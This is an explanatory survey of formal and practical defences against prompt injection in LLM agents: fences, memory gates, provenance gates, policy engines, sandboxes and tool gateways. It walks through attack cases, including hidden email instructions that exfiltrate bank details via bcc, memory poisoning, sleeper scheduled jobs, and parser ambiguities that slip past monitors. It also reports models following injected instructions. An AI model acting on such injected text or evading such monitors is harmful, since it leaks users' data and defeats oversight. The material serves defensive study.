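Real models routinely break the last condition by trying something else after a refusal. The fence would refuse the next attempt too, but the proof doesn't cover such a model. For assistants that never stop running, Dongol also has to assume that the model doesn't keep following injections forever.

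The security guarantee covers the contents and order of the messages an attacker receives, but not their timing. It also compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrive between reads, so a secret that changes that number can leak without violating the guarantee.

These results are all proofs, and none were tested on a live model. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the theory and 25 small example agents, about 31,600 lines in total. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code, but Isabelle rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it. It can't, however, detect a definition that describes real agents badly.

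The fence doesn't interfere with Maria's original request, because summarising an email involves no sending or fetching. If she asks for the summary to be sent to Jonas, the plan has to send mail after reading the email, so the fence blocks her message as well as the attacker's.

### Early, middle and late fences

The idea of relative security comes from research on processors, which run instructions early, based on a guess, and can leak data when the guess is wrong. A barrier placed just before the leaking instruction stops that kind of leak. With prompt injection, a barrier placed there is too late, because the injected text supplies the leaking call and the model may make that call at any moment after reading the text.

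Dongol shows this with three plans in which the agent itself asks the monitor to lock the sending tool. When retold using Maria's data, the plans differ only in the order of their steps.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read email, read bank details, lock | The bank details |
| Middle | Read email, lock, read bank details | Anything already in the assistant's memory |
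| Early | Lock, read email, read bank details | Nothing, because the monitor refuses it |

The middle fence fails because assistants seldom start with an empty memory. The bank details arrive only after the lock, but last week's payroll figures, kept from an earlier session, could leak between the email and the lock.

The same rule applies to a limit on the number of messages. If the assistant may send one message per run and the plan sends it before reading any email, an attacker cannot send another. If the plan reads email first, an attacker can use an injection to send the one allowed message, and Maria's own reply then fails.

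### What the host has to guarantee

The early fence is early only if the host calls the monitor before loading new content into the prompt. If a mail program loads new messages first, the fence becomes a late one. Dongol lists seven assumptions of this kind, and an identifiable part of the application is responsible for each.

| Assumption | What must hold | Responsible part of the host |
|---|---|---|
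| Trusted execution | The model cannot skip or alter the plan's steps | The program that runs the plan |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | The tool gateway |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read | The mail and web connectors |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect an attacker can see | The gateway's error handling |
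| Limited observation | Attackers see neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | The user interface and the logs |
| Fresh sessions | A reset removes everything the model retains from untrusted text | The session store and long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | Attackers cannot write to sources that count as trusted | The labelling step |

Several of these assumptions are easy to break by accident. An application that runs tool calls in parallel has to put them in some order for the monitor. A window that shows Maria her summary violates limited observation if it loads a remote picture mentioned in the text, because requesting the picture sends a message to somebody's server. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations isn't a trusted channel. The host can tell Maria that the monitor refused something without violating silent denials, but an automatic error reply to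 the supplier would break that assumption.

Dongol notes that a test harness like AgentDojo's, which checks and executes every call itself, satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads, but an agent with its own unmonitored browser does not.

The theorem's largest exclusion is any agent whose model chooses each call as it goes along, because such an agent has no plan from before the untrusted read to serve as a reference for comparison. Most agents work this way, with the model reading a tool's reply and then picking the next tool. FIDES is also excluded when its planner does this, even though Dongol's fence is essentially FIDES's rule for consequential actions applied to the whole context. A firm can still put a fence around such an agent and expect the monitor to refuse the withdrawn tools, but it can't cite this theorem to claim that nothing leaks.

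The theorem also does not cover tools whose replies depend on the request. For example, an attacker who runs the assistant's search engine can see the query, which may contain private data, and tailor the reply to it. The theorem does not cover multi-agent systems or planner mistakes either.

### Actions that leak nothing

An injected payment can ruin Maria's firm without revealing any secrets. Relative security does not cover this harm, so *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol's companion paper, adds two properties. Relative integrity, which covers actions, requires that if an attacker's text can change what the agent does, the reference can produce the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions.

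Suppose Maria asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. A hidden instruction to also pay a second account violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice. Relative integrity still holds if the hidden instruction only changes the payee, since an invoice that openly named the attacker's account would have had the same effect. This weakness is in the plan, which takes the payee from the invoice, so only a change to the plan or the policy will remove it.

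The other property, relative robustness, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both a leak and its accompanying actions. An example from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players told a model to admit anyone who knew a secret code, shows why this matters. One 18-character input, which merely claimed to be the correct password, got past 43 players' defences. Dongol imagined a private record behind each defence and replayed the model's recorded answers. The leaks and the actions each looked acceptable when checked separately, because somebody who guessed a given code would also have obtained that record from the reference. But no single input would have obtained all 43 records from the reference, so robustness fails. Comparing the code in ordinary software, instead of asking the model, fixes this flaw. The 43 defences were chosen to illustrate the flaw, so they aren't evidence of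 how common it is.

The fence theorem also applies to both properties, under the same conditions. In a banking task from AgentDojo, withdrawing the payment tool before the agent reads a bill stops both the injected payment and the genuine one. A list of permitted payees restricts the agent less, but it wouldn't prevent a second payment to someone on the list.

### Notes that survive a reset

An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools restored between emails. In Dongol's example of a faulty loop, each new trusted report restores the sending tool while the previous email is still in the model's context, so the model can follow instructions in the old email using the new permission. A session fence restores the tools only when the host starts a fresh session, and the fence theorem covers this design.

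If an assistant has long-term memory, a fresh session can still contain injected text. Suppose Maria's assistant reads the supplier's email on Monday and saves a note about the delivery that includes some of the hidden paragraph. On Tuesday the host opens a session with an empty conversation, the monitor restores the tools, and the host loads the assistant's notes. The model now has the attacker's text and permission to send mail, even though no visible trace of Monday's conversation remains.

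In 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory and so expose what the user wrote in later conversations. In Dongol's model of the case, the reset empties the context and the taint rule works as defined. The defense fails because the monitor treats loading the memory as part of starting the session, when it is an untrusted read. If loading the memory triggers the fence like any other untrusted read, the theorem applies again.

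The drawback is that an assistant that loads its notes at the start of each session begins every session without the withdrawn tools. The alternative is to forbid the assistant to save anything after an untrusted read, and then trust the memory. Dongol's model can't be used to evaluate this alternative because it doesn't represent what a write stores.

### PerMIT: confirming individual memories

*PerMIT* avoids tainting the whole session by labelling each stored item and applying the dual-LLM pattern to memory. The protected model, which plans and chooses tools, can read only items that the user typed or confirmed. A separate reader model searches the rest and returns opaque handles, which refer to text without revealing it. Text can reach the protected model only through a gate that shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, then waits for the user to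 decide.

On Tuesday, then, the assistant could see that it had a note from the supplier but could not read it. If it needed the delivery date, it would ask Maria to confirm it. A faithful display would also show her any white text in that value before she confirmed it.

Unlike Dongol's theorem, this one doesn't need a plan in advance, because the model may choose any operation the memory interface offers. Jiang and colleagues, PerMIT's designers, prove two things. Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something she confirmed, byte for byte, for that tool. And if two runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ start alike, with the same typed inputs and the same random choices, then

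$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2),$$

where DT is everything the gate displayed and every decision taken there, and Beh is what the protected model did. Hidden text can influence the model only through what appeared at the gate.

The proofs assume that labels follow the source, that nobody can alter a stored item, that the display is accurate, and that accepting a value authorises it. The proof checker Lean 4 has verified the core for a single user, but the files are available only on request.

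A confirmation also authorises more than Maria may expect. It holds for that value and that tool indefinitely, whatever the task, the position of the argument or the rest of the call. If she confirms an address so that the assistant can send a delivery query, the assistant could later send a bank statement there without a new confirmation.

The designers tested PerMIT with live models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which poisoned text enters memory in one session and takes effect in a later one. The table gives task performance, as a harmonic mean over seven abilities, followed by the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

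| Memory system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no defence | 82 / 0 | 67 / 10 | 54 / 80 | 99 / 20 |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 96 / 0 | 91 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, the model reviews its own requests | 90 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 79 / 0 |

Even a gate that accepted everything let few attacks through, so the benchmark is a weak test of how good the reviewers are. Three of the models did better with PerMIT than with ordinary retrieval, probably in part because PerMIT's reader searches large stores well. GPT-5.4 did clearly worse. Nobody has yet searched for payloads tuned to fool the reviewing models. If a firm puts a model at the gate, that model becomes part of the TCB.

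### Sleeper channels in assistants that never stop

An attacker's text can also be stored outside an assistant's notes. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies assistants such as OpenClaw that run continuously under their owner's identity. These assistants can write their own skills (reusable instructions for a task), change files and schedule jobs. Text that arrives through one route may persist in any of these and take effect weeks later through another, with no attacker present. A scheduled job may run outside the assistant, so ending a session does not stop it.

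The paper's main example is an attack with no obvious break-in. An email recommends a daily check of some service and gives an address for the reports. The assistant saves this in a note. Days later the owner asks for "that daily check" from the email, and the assistant schedules a job that reports to the attacker. OpenClaw treats the request as the owner's. The owner did ask for the check, but the reporting address came from the email.

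Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed leading model the note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. The model proposed the harmful job in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. These small tests covered only the model's proposals, without a running assistant, but they suggest that a warning in the prompt is poor protection.

Their defence is a gate outside the model. As PACT does, the runtime records the sources behind everything it stores. For a proposed action $a$, let $\Pi(a)$ be the sources of everything the model has seen in the session, including notes it has recalled, and let $T$ be the sources the owner trusts. For the kinds of action the gate recognises, with every contributing source on record, the rule is

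$$\text{allow } a \iff \Pi(a) \subseteq T \ \text{ or the owner has approved exactly } a.$$

Maria's Monday note would carry the supplier's tag into Tuesday's session only if the assistant recalled it. A session that never reads the note doesn't get the tag, which is an improvement on treating the whole memory as one untrusted source. When a long session's history is shortened to save space, the shortened version must keep the tags.

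The accompanying theorem is that every action the gate releases satisfies the rule. This nearly follows from the definition of the gate, so the guarantee depends mostly on the theorem's seven assumptions. To track sources, every read and write must pass one of ten checkpoints, only the component that receives outside messages may set the original tags, and the runtime must be able to list everything that influenced an action or else refuse it. Approvals must arrive through separate, hardware-attested equipment that the model can't write to. The runtime must verify who issued each approval, accept it only once, and bind it to the exact action with a hash (a short fingerprint) that nobody can forge.

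The published code passes 42 tests and connects five of the ten checkpoints to the scheduling path, partly through stand-ins for OpenClaw's functions. Thirteen of the tests only check that the cited lines exist in OpenClaw's source. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet deployed the gate, tested it against adaptive attacks or measured how much work it blocks, but say they will. The approvals could be a heavy burden, because once the model has read one outside email, every message, file change and scheduled job in that session needs its own approval. PerMIT lets Maria reuse a confirmation, which makes it both more convenient and riskier.

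### Keeping users and applications apart

If Maria and Jonas share one installation, the host needs a separate session for each. Otherwise Jonas could start a new conversation and clear the taint on Maria's while her supplier's email is still in the model's context. Shared memory creates another path between them, since an item that is harmless for Jonas may mislead Maria's assistant, even if nobody intended an attack.

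PerMIT has an optional scheme for sharing memories among many users. An item becomes usable without further confirmation after $N$ different users have endorsed it for a given tool, and a panel of later users decides disputes. Suppose the attacker controls at most $f$ identities, of which $f_s$ can sit on a panel with $k$ seats, and that $m$ votes clear an item. If honest users catch a poisoned item with probability at least $q$, the chance that it gets through in one attempt is at most

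$$(1-q)^{N-f} + \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(k-f_s,\, 1-q) \ge m-f_s\right].$$

The first term is the chance that the honest endorsers all miss the poison, and the second is the chance that enough honest panel members miss it. With the designers' example settings, the bound is about 0.9%. Raising $N$ reduces only the first term, so beyond some point better reviewers help more than additional ones. Reviewers who make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all use the same model, raise the risk.

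The bound held in five billion simulated attempts. In a trial with communities of up to 90 real agents, none of 12 planted items gained general acceptance, but with so few attempts the true acceptance rate could exceed 20%. The bound also gives no protection if the attacker can register more than $f$ accounts, so the TCB must include whoever issues the accounts.

Connected applications raise a similar problem, because a model reads the description of every tool before it uses any of them. In one of Dongol's cases, a malicious tool server's description makes the agent misuse an honest server's mail tool. The leak goes through the honest server, so withdrawing only the malicious server's tools doesn't stop it. The fence has to withdraw every tool the injected text could invoke, except the exact one the plan needs.

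IsolateGPT, a 2024 preprint by Yuhao Wu, Franziska Roesner and colleagues, was an early attempt to separate applications. Each application runs in its own compartment with its own model and memory, and a trusted hub passes requests between compartments, with the user's permission where needed. A malicious invoicing plug-in therefore can't directly read what the mail plug-in has seen. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for three quarters of the queries tested. The user also has to answer permission requests, and a request she approves can still carry an attacker's text across the boundary.

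Evan Li, Tushin Mallick and colleagues presented ACE at the NDSS security conference in 2026. They first attacked IsolateGPT, showing that a malicious application could still interfere with how the system planned and carried out a task. ACE writes an abstract plan from trusted information alone, and only then matches its steps to the installed applications. It checks the resulting plan against the user's rules about where data may go, and keeps the applications apart while the plan runs. In their tests, ACE withstood the new attacks and those in two existing benchmarks.

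Like other designs that plan first, ACE gives up some flexibility. If the supplier's email requires a step that nobody foresaw, the assistant can't add it based on the email, and Maria has to make a new request. But ACE has a plan before any untrusted text arrives, which Dongol's theorem requires and most agents lack.

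## Writing and maintaining the policy

ACE checks plans against the user's rules about where data may go, and Dongol's fence withdraws tools that someone has listed. Neither helps if whoever wrote the rules forgot a destination or a tool. A monitor compares each proposed action only with the rules it has, so if a rule is missing or too broad, it lets a harmful action through and logs an ordinary approval. Shivakumar and colleagues note that a separate test of the task's outcome may reveal such a gap.

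### A policy for one request

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise the supplier's latest message and send the summary to Jonas. A policy for this request needs only three lines:

```
allow read_mail  when folder = "Inbox"
allow send_mail  when to = "jonas@firm.example", at most once
deny  everything else
```

The policy's last line is default denial, which blocks any action the rules don't allow. If the hidden paragraph makes the model write to an outside address or fetch a web address, the monitor blocks the first because the recipient isn't allowed and the second because no rule covers fetching. Forgetting to write a rule for a tool therefore only inconveniences Maria. If the last line were "allow everything else", forgetting the fetch tool could let the firm's bank details leak.

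This policy still lets an attacker obtain the bank details, because it doesn't mention the mail tool's `bcc` field, which sends hidden copies. The hidden paragraph can make the model add the bank details to the summary and put the attacker's address in that field. The `to` field still contains Jonas's address, so the call matches the rule for sending mail and the monitor allows it. Default denial doesn't help, because it applies only to calls that match no rule.

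Listing the fields a message may have and refusing any call with others is safer for the firm than requiring an empty `bcc` field. Agenra's permissions use this kind of list. If a later version of the mail tool adds a new field, the monitor refuses calls that use it until somebody allows the field.

Security professionals also recommend default denial. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes September 2026 guidance from security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They call default denial at the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. To apply it at scale, they suggest Cedar or Open Policy Agent, two engines that evaluate written rules separately from the application's code. They would send high-impact actions to a person whatever the system's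 confidence score, and let low-impact actions with a high score run unattended. Either engine would apply the conditions in Maria's three lines exactly as written, so the hole would remain. Both engines evaluate each request separately, so the application would have to count the messages to enforce "at most once".

### Fixed policies and generated ones

The three lines suit one request and would block the assistant if Maria next asked it to answer the supplier. A firm can write one policy for all requests, prepare templates for common tasks, or have a language model write a policy for each request.

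*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks, with an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. When the policy forbade every change, the agent completed no tasks, because every task required writing something. When the policy allowed everything except deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks on average, but the policy didn't stop inappropriate actions, such as following an instruction in a mailbox message to forward emails.

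The Conseca system has a language model write the policy from the user's request. The agent completed 12.0 tasks with Conseca, compared with 14.0 with no policy. Conseca refused the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These are early results from invented data and a single planted message.

The model that writes the policy receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. It never receives the text of an email. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses and file names. An outsider who can choose a file name can therefore get text into the model's input, for example by sending an attachment that the assistant saves under its original name.

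The generated rules can also be wrong without any attack. For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca's example policy turns off deletion and restricts who may receive a reply. According to the accompanying explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work contacts. But the rule, as printed, accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including `eve@work.com.attacker.example`. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the explanations match the rules. Maria could approve the explanation, but she probably couldn't spot the mistake in the rule.

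Conseca also can't write a good policy for "do what my manager's email asks", because the necessary permissions depend on text the policy writer isn't allowed to read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such requests by updating the policy while the agent works. In its example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks turn out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for both to the policy.

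As mentioned earlier, Progent's solver determines whether such a change needs approval. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Adding the Slack tool therefore needs approval. An injected request to forward the inbox would also need approval, even if it fooled the model that writes the updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned that adversarial text in a tool's reply could loosen the policy through an update. The May 2026 version of Progent prevents this as long as the approver refuses the expansion.

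That is a lot to ask of an approver. In the Slack example, the approved update lets the agent write to anyone, and the policy narrows to the user's account only after the agent looks up that account. If an attacker could falsify the lookup, the policy would narrow to the attacker's account instead. The solver would accept this narrower policy because the approver had already allowed every recipient.

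In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent, 2.5% with only its initial policy, and 1.0% with the full system. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion in the main tests, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show how well GPT-4o writes policies, not how much the approval step adds. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly review them.

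### Fixed limits on a generated policy

A firm can put a fixed policy above the one Progent generates, and the generated policy can't allow what the fixed policy explicitly prohibits or prohibit what it explicitly allows. Shi and colleagues also state that the two together never allow more than the fixed policy does alone. This doesn't follow from their algorithm, which lets the generated policy decide whenever the fixed one has no matching rule. If Maria's firm never wants the assistant to pay a new account, it must explicitly prohibit this in the fixed policy rather than just leave payments out.

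Agenra is stricter. Every action needs a permission in both the user's list and the application's list, so an omission from either blocks it.

The table compares the approaches, including the templates that DelegateGuard uses.

| Policy | Who or what must get it right | What untrusted content could influence | Legitimate work it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Author of the rules | Nothing in the policy | Anything the author did not foresee or thought too risky in general |
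| Chosen from templates | Authors of the templates, and the program that chooses one | Nothing, if the choice depends only on the user's request | Requests that fit no template |
| Generated once (Conseca) | Policy-writing model, and the developer who marks context as trusted | The whole policy, if an outsider can write to the trusted context | Steps that depend on text the model may not read |
| Generated and updated (Progent) | Policy-writing model, solver and approver | Proposed changes, of which only narrowings take effect without approval | Steps the model left out, if the approver refuses to add them |

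### DelegateGuard's contract

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses templates for agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. A trusted program called the adapter turns the user's task into a grant, which specifies its holder, purpose, kinds of data, operations, permitted destinations and how many times agents may pass the work on. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a broader one, and cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it.

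These rules can't correct a mistake in the original grant, so the adapter has a contract with five items, each of which can still fail. The examples apply the contract to Maria's firm.

| Item in the contract | Example | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The data source assigns the labels | The accounting system marks the bank details as confidential | The source assigns the wrong label |
| A workflow schema defines the access a task needs | "Summarise and send to a colleague" covers reading mail and sending one message | The schema is too broad |
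| A user or company rule confirms each new outside destination | Maria confirms the supplier's address | She confirms a lookalike address |
| A signed log records the grants | The firm can look up who allowed what | A gap in the log leaves nobody accountable |
| Default denial | Data without a label can't leave the firm | Useful work stops |

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested which mistakes matter most by altering the grants and labels while leaving the monitor unchanged. With the correct grants, the monitor blocked all 45 scripted attacks and allowed all 45 matching harmless actions. Adding one outside destination for convenience let 30 attacks through, and the other 15 failed only because they relied on cancelled grants. Omitting the permission to transmit data blocked all 45 harmless actions, while adding an unused operation had no effect. The proportions come from the design of the scripts,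 but the results support confirming outside destinations more carefully than anything else in a grant.

A permitted destination can also be more public than the policy's author realised. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine. All nine leaks were in code review, where the permitted destination was a comment that outsiders could read.

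### What Agenra's proof covers

An Agenra policy declares data sources and destinations, the operations that connect them, and how each operation changes a label. A task contract lists which actions are permitted, on which resources and how many times. In the report example, the contract allows one read, one directory lookup and one message to Alice. The monitor counts the message as sent before it calls the mail tool, and doesn't restore the permission if the tool fails. This prevents a second message when the first went out despite an error, but it also stops the agent from retrying a delivery that actually failed.

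The core of the monitor is written in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. The proofs concern the same functions that run when the agent makes a call. They establish, among other things, that:

- an argument with a required origin comes from the operation that the policy names;
- no permission is used more often than its limit allows;
- for policies that meet certain conditions, nothing derived from a confidential source goes into an outgoing message unless it passed through an operation trusted to release it.

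The proofs don't cover the surrounding Python code, which translates the policy for Lean, passes calls and results back and forth, and runs the tools. If the translation loses a condition, Lean will correctly enforce a weaker policy than the original. The Python code must also run exactly the call that Lean approved. The barrier that keeps the agent from changing the policy doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code in the same process, so it works only if the agent is limited to the official interface.

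The proof also doesn't cover the policy's descriptions of the tools. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' tests, the description of a batch tool left out some of the tool's effects, and the monitor let the tool make a deletion that no rule allowed.

In tests with real models, a fixed attack made an unprotected Qwen agent send the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. With Agenra, the agent never sent it, but a simple guard the researchers hand-wrote for this task worked just as well, so the tests don't show any benefit from the proof. Under attack, Qwen completed only five of the 20 deliveries, with or without a guard.

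### Terminal commands

Agenra requires each tool's behavior to be specified in advance. A programming agent with terminal access doesn't fit this model, because a command such as `python tidy.py` doesn't show which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running each command in a disposable sandbox before it can affect the real system.

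The sandbox stores file changes in a temporary layer and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. Tether records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A monitor written in Lean then applies the policy to these actions. If the monitor permits them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, Tether discards both.

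Tether also keeps a label for each file. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless status report but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Cedar checks each request separately, so it can't make this distinction by itself. In August 2026, AWS announced an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. According to Sistla and colleagues, Dogwood can take earlier tool calls into account but keeps no lasting labels on files. They didn't test it on their benchmarks, partly because its sandbox can't run arbitrary Linux programs.

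System calls don't reveal exactly how data moves inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them all.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings of programming agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command.

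| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless recordings blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score comes from a comparison that included only recordings in which Tether could model every action. This excludes background processes and databases, which Tether can block but can't yet analyse. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the recordings in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require judging the content, such as whether a permitted edit to a program is malicious. The researchers also refined the policy using recordings from the same benchmarks, so Tether would probably do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

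Seven properties of the policy have been proved for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into the right actions, which early versions did not always do. When another model tried to get around the monitor, 40% of its attacks succeeded at first, partly because Tether did not account for hard links, which give one file several names. After three rounds of fixes, none succeeded. The translation code is therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB), along with the operating system, the sandbox and the proxy.

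### Changing the policy safely

Besides keeping the agent away from the policy files, the firm has to decide which people may edit them. Maria can reasonably confirm one address for one task, but a permanent new destination affects everyone in the firm. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, one person would propose such a change and another would approve it. Progent's priority order for fixed policies also helps, because it prevents a user's own rules from undoing a company prohibition.

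A reviewer needs to know what an edit changes in practice. Progent's solver can show whether a new policy allows any single call that the old one refused, but this isn't enough if permissions run out. The following example adapts one about deletions from Shivakumar and colleagues. Maria's assistant has one permission to pay supplier B and another to pay supplier A, each valid once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then extends the first permission to cover both suppliers. Both policies allow a single payment to either supplier, so comparing single calls shows no difference. But under the new policy, if the assistant pays A first, it uses the extended permission and can no longer pay B. It could also pay A twice, which the old policy prevented.

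Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that worked before an edit will still work afterwards. In a set of 51 edits, it confirmed all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Each check took about a tenth of a second. The researchers wrote the edits themselves, so the set may not resemble the changes that firms make.

A policy edit can be dangerous even if it breaks no workflow, such as raising the limit on Alice's report from one message to two. A firm therefore needs to test both that required tasks still work and that forbidden actions remain impossible. Tether's seven properties describe what must never happen, and its designers rechecked them after each policy revision. Agenra can also search for forbidden sequences, but the search slows quickly as the sequences get longer. For the report application, it took less than a second for sequences of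 up to six events and over two and a half minutes for up to eight.

A policy can become wrong without anybody editing it. For example, the effect of Maria's three lines would change if the mail tool's next version automatically copied every message to an archive on someone else's server. The safest response is to keep each tool at a fixed version and treat an update as a new tool, which default denial blocks until somebody has reviewed it and repeated both sets of tests.

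Those tests should run the tool itself, because its description may be wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues modelled a change to the message limit in Dyad, an open-source program for building apps. When they ran Dyad's code, they found that it restores a user's allowance after a failed message, but their model counted the failure against the limit.

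## The tool gateway: making every action pass the check

A well-tested policy protects Maria's firm only if every message passes through the tool gateway and the mail tool then sends exactly what the monitor approved. Tools often don't enforce the policy themselves. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service benchmarks in which some tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids. The policy exists only as a document the model is instructed to follow. If the model cancels a non-refundable booking, the cancellation goes through without an error. The check therefore has to happen before the tool runs.

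### One message to Jonas

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send its summary to Jonas, and the firm requires her approval for any message sent after the assistant has read an outsider's email. The model proposes a call to the mail tool as structured text, usually in the JSON format, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The gateway then does six things:

1. It parses the text into named fields and refuses the call if the text is malformed or contains a field that the approved description of the tool doesn't list.
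2. It puts the values in standard form. `Jonas <jonas@firm.example>` becomes `jonas@firm.example`, and a shortened file path becomes the full path.
3. It gives the result to the monitor, which compares it with the policy and the labels. The recipient comes from Maria's request, so the monitor allows it.
4. It stores the call, shows it to Maria and waits for her approval.
5. It runs the stored call, using a mail password that the model never sees.
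6. It labels the tool's reply before the model can read it.

The standard form matters because models write the same call in many ways. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether agents ask before acting, compared 1,133 calls that models made to the expected tool with the exact call each scenario had proposed. A strict comparison rejected 477 of them. According to an automatic classification, 357 of these differed only in form, 59 had a changed value and 17 had a different target. A human audit found the classification imperfect but confirmed that differences in form caused many of the false rejections. A gateway that compared raw text would refuse many legitimate calls, and one that compared loosely might miss the 17 with a different target.

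The monitor must also apply each rule to the right field. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, found that eight draft rules for an airline and one for a shop referred to an argument the tool didn't have. Those rules would have blocked the tool permanently, which somebody would soon notice. In a version for AgentDojo, a prohibition counted as not violated when its argument was missing, so the same mistake let the call through. If Maria's firm forbids outside addresses in a field called `recipient` but the mail tool's field is called `to`, nobody will notice until a message has gone out. NOMOS catches such errors by comparing the names in the rules with those in the tool's description, which takes milliseconds and needs no model.

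It is easy to forget to label the reply from a tool that only sends messages. But if Jonas's mailbox is full, the reply may be an error message from a mail server, and an outside recipient's server can put any text in that message. The gateway should give such text the same low label as an email. It must also match each reply to the call that produced it, or a web page's text could get the label of an internal file.

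### Two readings of the same call

The gateway and the mail tool are often separate programs in different languages, and each may parse the call separately. Because the JSON standard leaves some details to the parser, the monitor can approve a message to Jonas while the mail tool reads the same text as a message to somebody else, even though neither program has a bug on its own. The log will show only the approved version. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, examined 4,693 tool descriptions in use and found 558 for which different components arrived at different arguments or verdicts.

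The paper's remedy is to parse each call once, keep only the fields in the approved description, and run that parsed call. None of its 7,412 crafted inputs got past this defence. Validating the call against the tool's description did not stop the attacks, and neither did checking a parsed copy and then forwarding the original text, because the tool still parsed the original in its own way. Comparing two parsers' results worked only for some inputs. If the tool runs in another process, the gateway should rewrite the approved call in a form that can be read only one way, and add a cryptographic seal so that nobody can alter it on the way.

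The simplest attacks of this kind require control over the connection between the components or over a tool's description. An attacker who can only email Maria can do less, because none of the ten models tested put an ambiguous field into the call itself. The models did copy ambiguous fields into arguments that themselves contained structured text, so the gateway has to parse those arguments too.

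### Changes after the check

A call that was safe when the monitor checked it can also become unsafe before the tool runs it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose the call to the mail tool names a file to attach. The file contains a harmless summary when the monitor checks it, but another process replaces the contents with the bank details before the tool opens it.

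*Mind the Gap* (2025) studied such flaws in agents and proposed three remedies. The first rewrites the prompt so that the agent is less likely to plan a risky sequence. The second monitors for pairs of calls in which the agent checks something and later acts on it. The third replaces such a pair with a single tool that does both, which leaves no gap between them. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three together reduced the share of runs with a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks, a small gain for a security measure. GPT-4o decided which pairs of calls were risky, so the monitor would miss any pair that GPT-4o misjudged. The review also describes a later study that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents. It arises there because a web page can change between the agent's decision to click and the click.

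Waiting for approval makes the gap much longer. Maria may take an hour to answer, and if the model has to write the call again afterwards, it may write a different one. In *DelegationBench*, 66 of the 477 rejected calls came from the part of the test that follows an approval. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by saving the complete call while the request is pending and then running the saved copy. The agent can work on other things while it waits.

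Agenra, a system by Shivakumar and colleagues, ties each approval to the exact stored values and uses it up before the tool runs. If the assistant edits the summary after Maria approves it, the approval no longer applies. Nor does it apply to a recomputed summary with identical wording, because the new text is a separate value that may have come from a different source.

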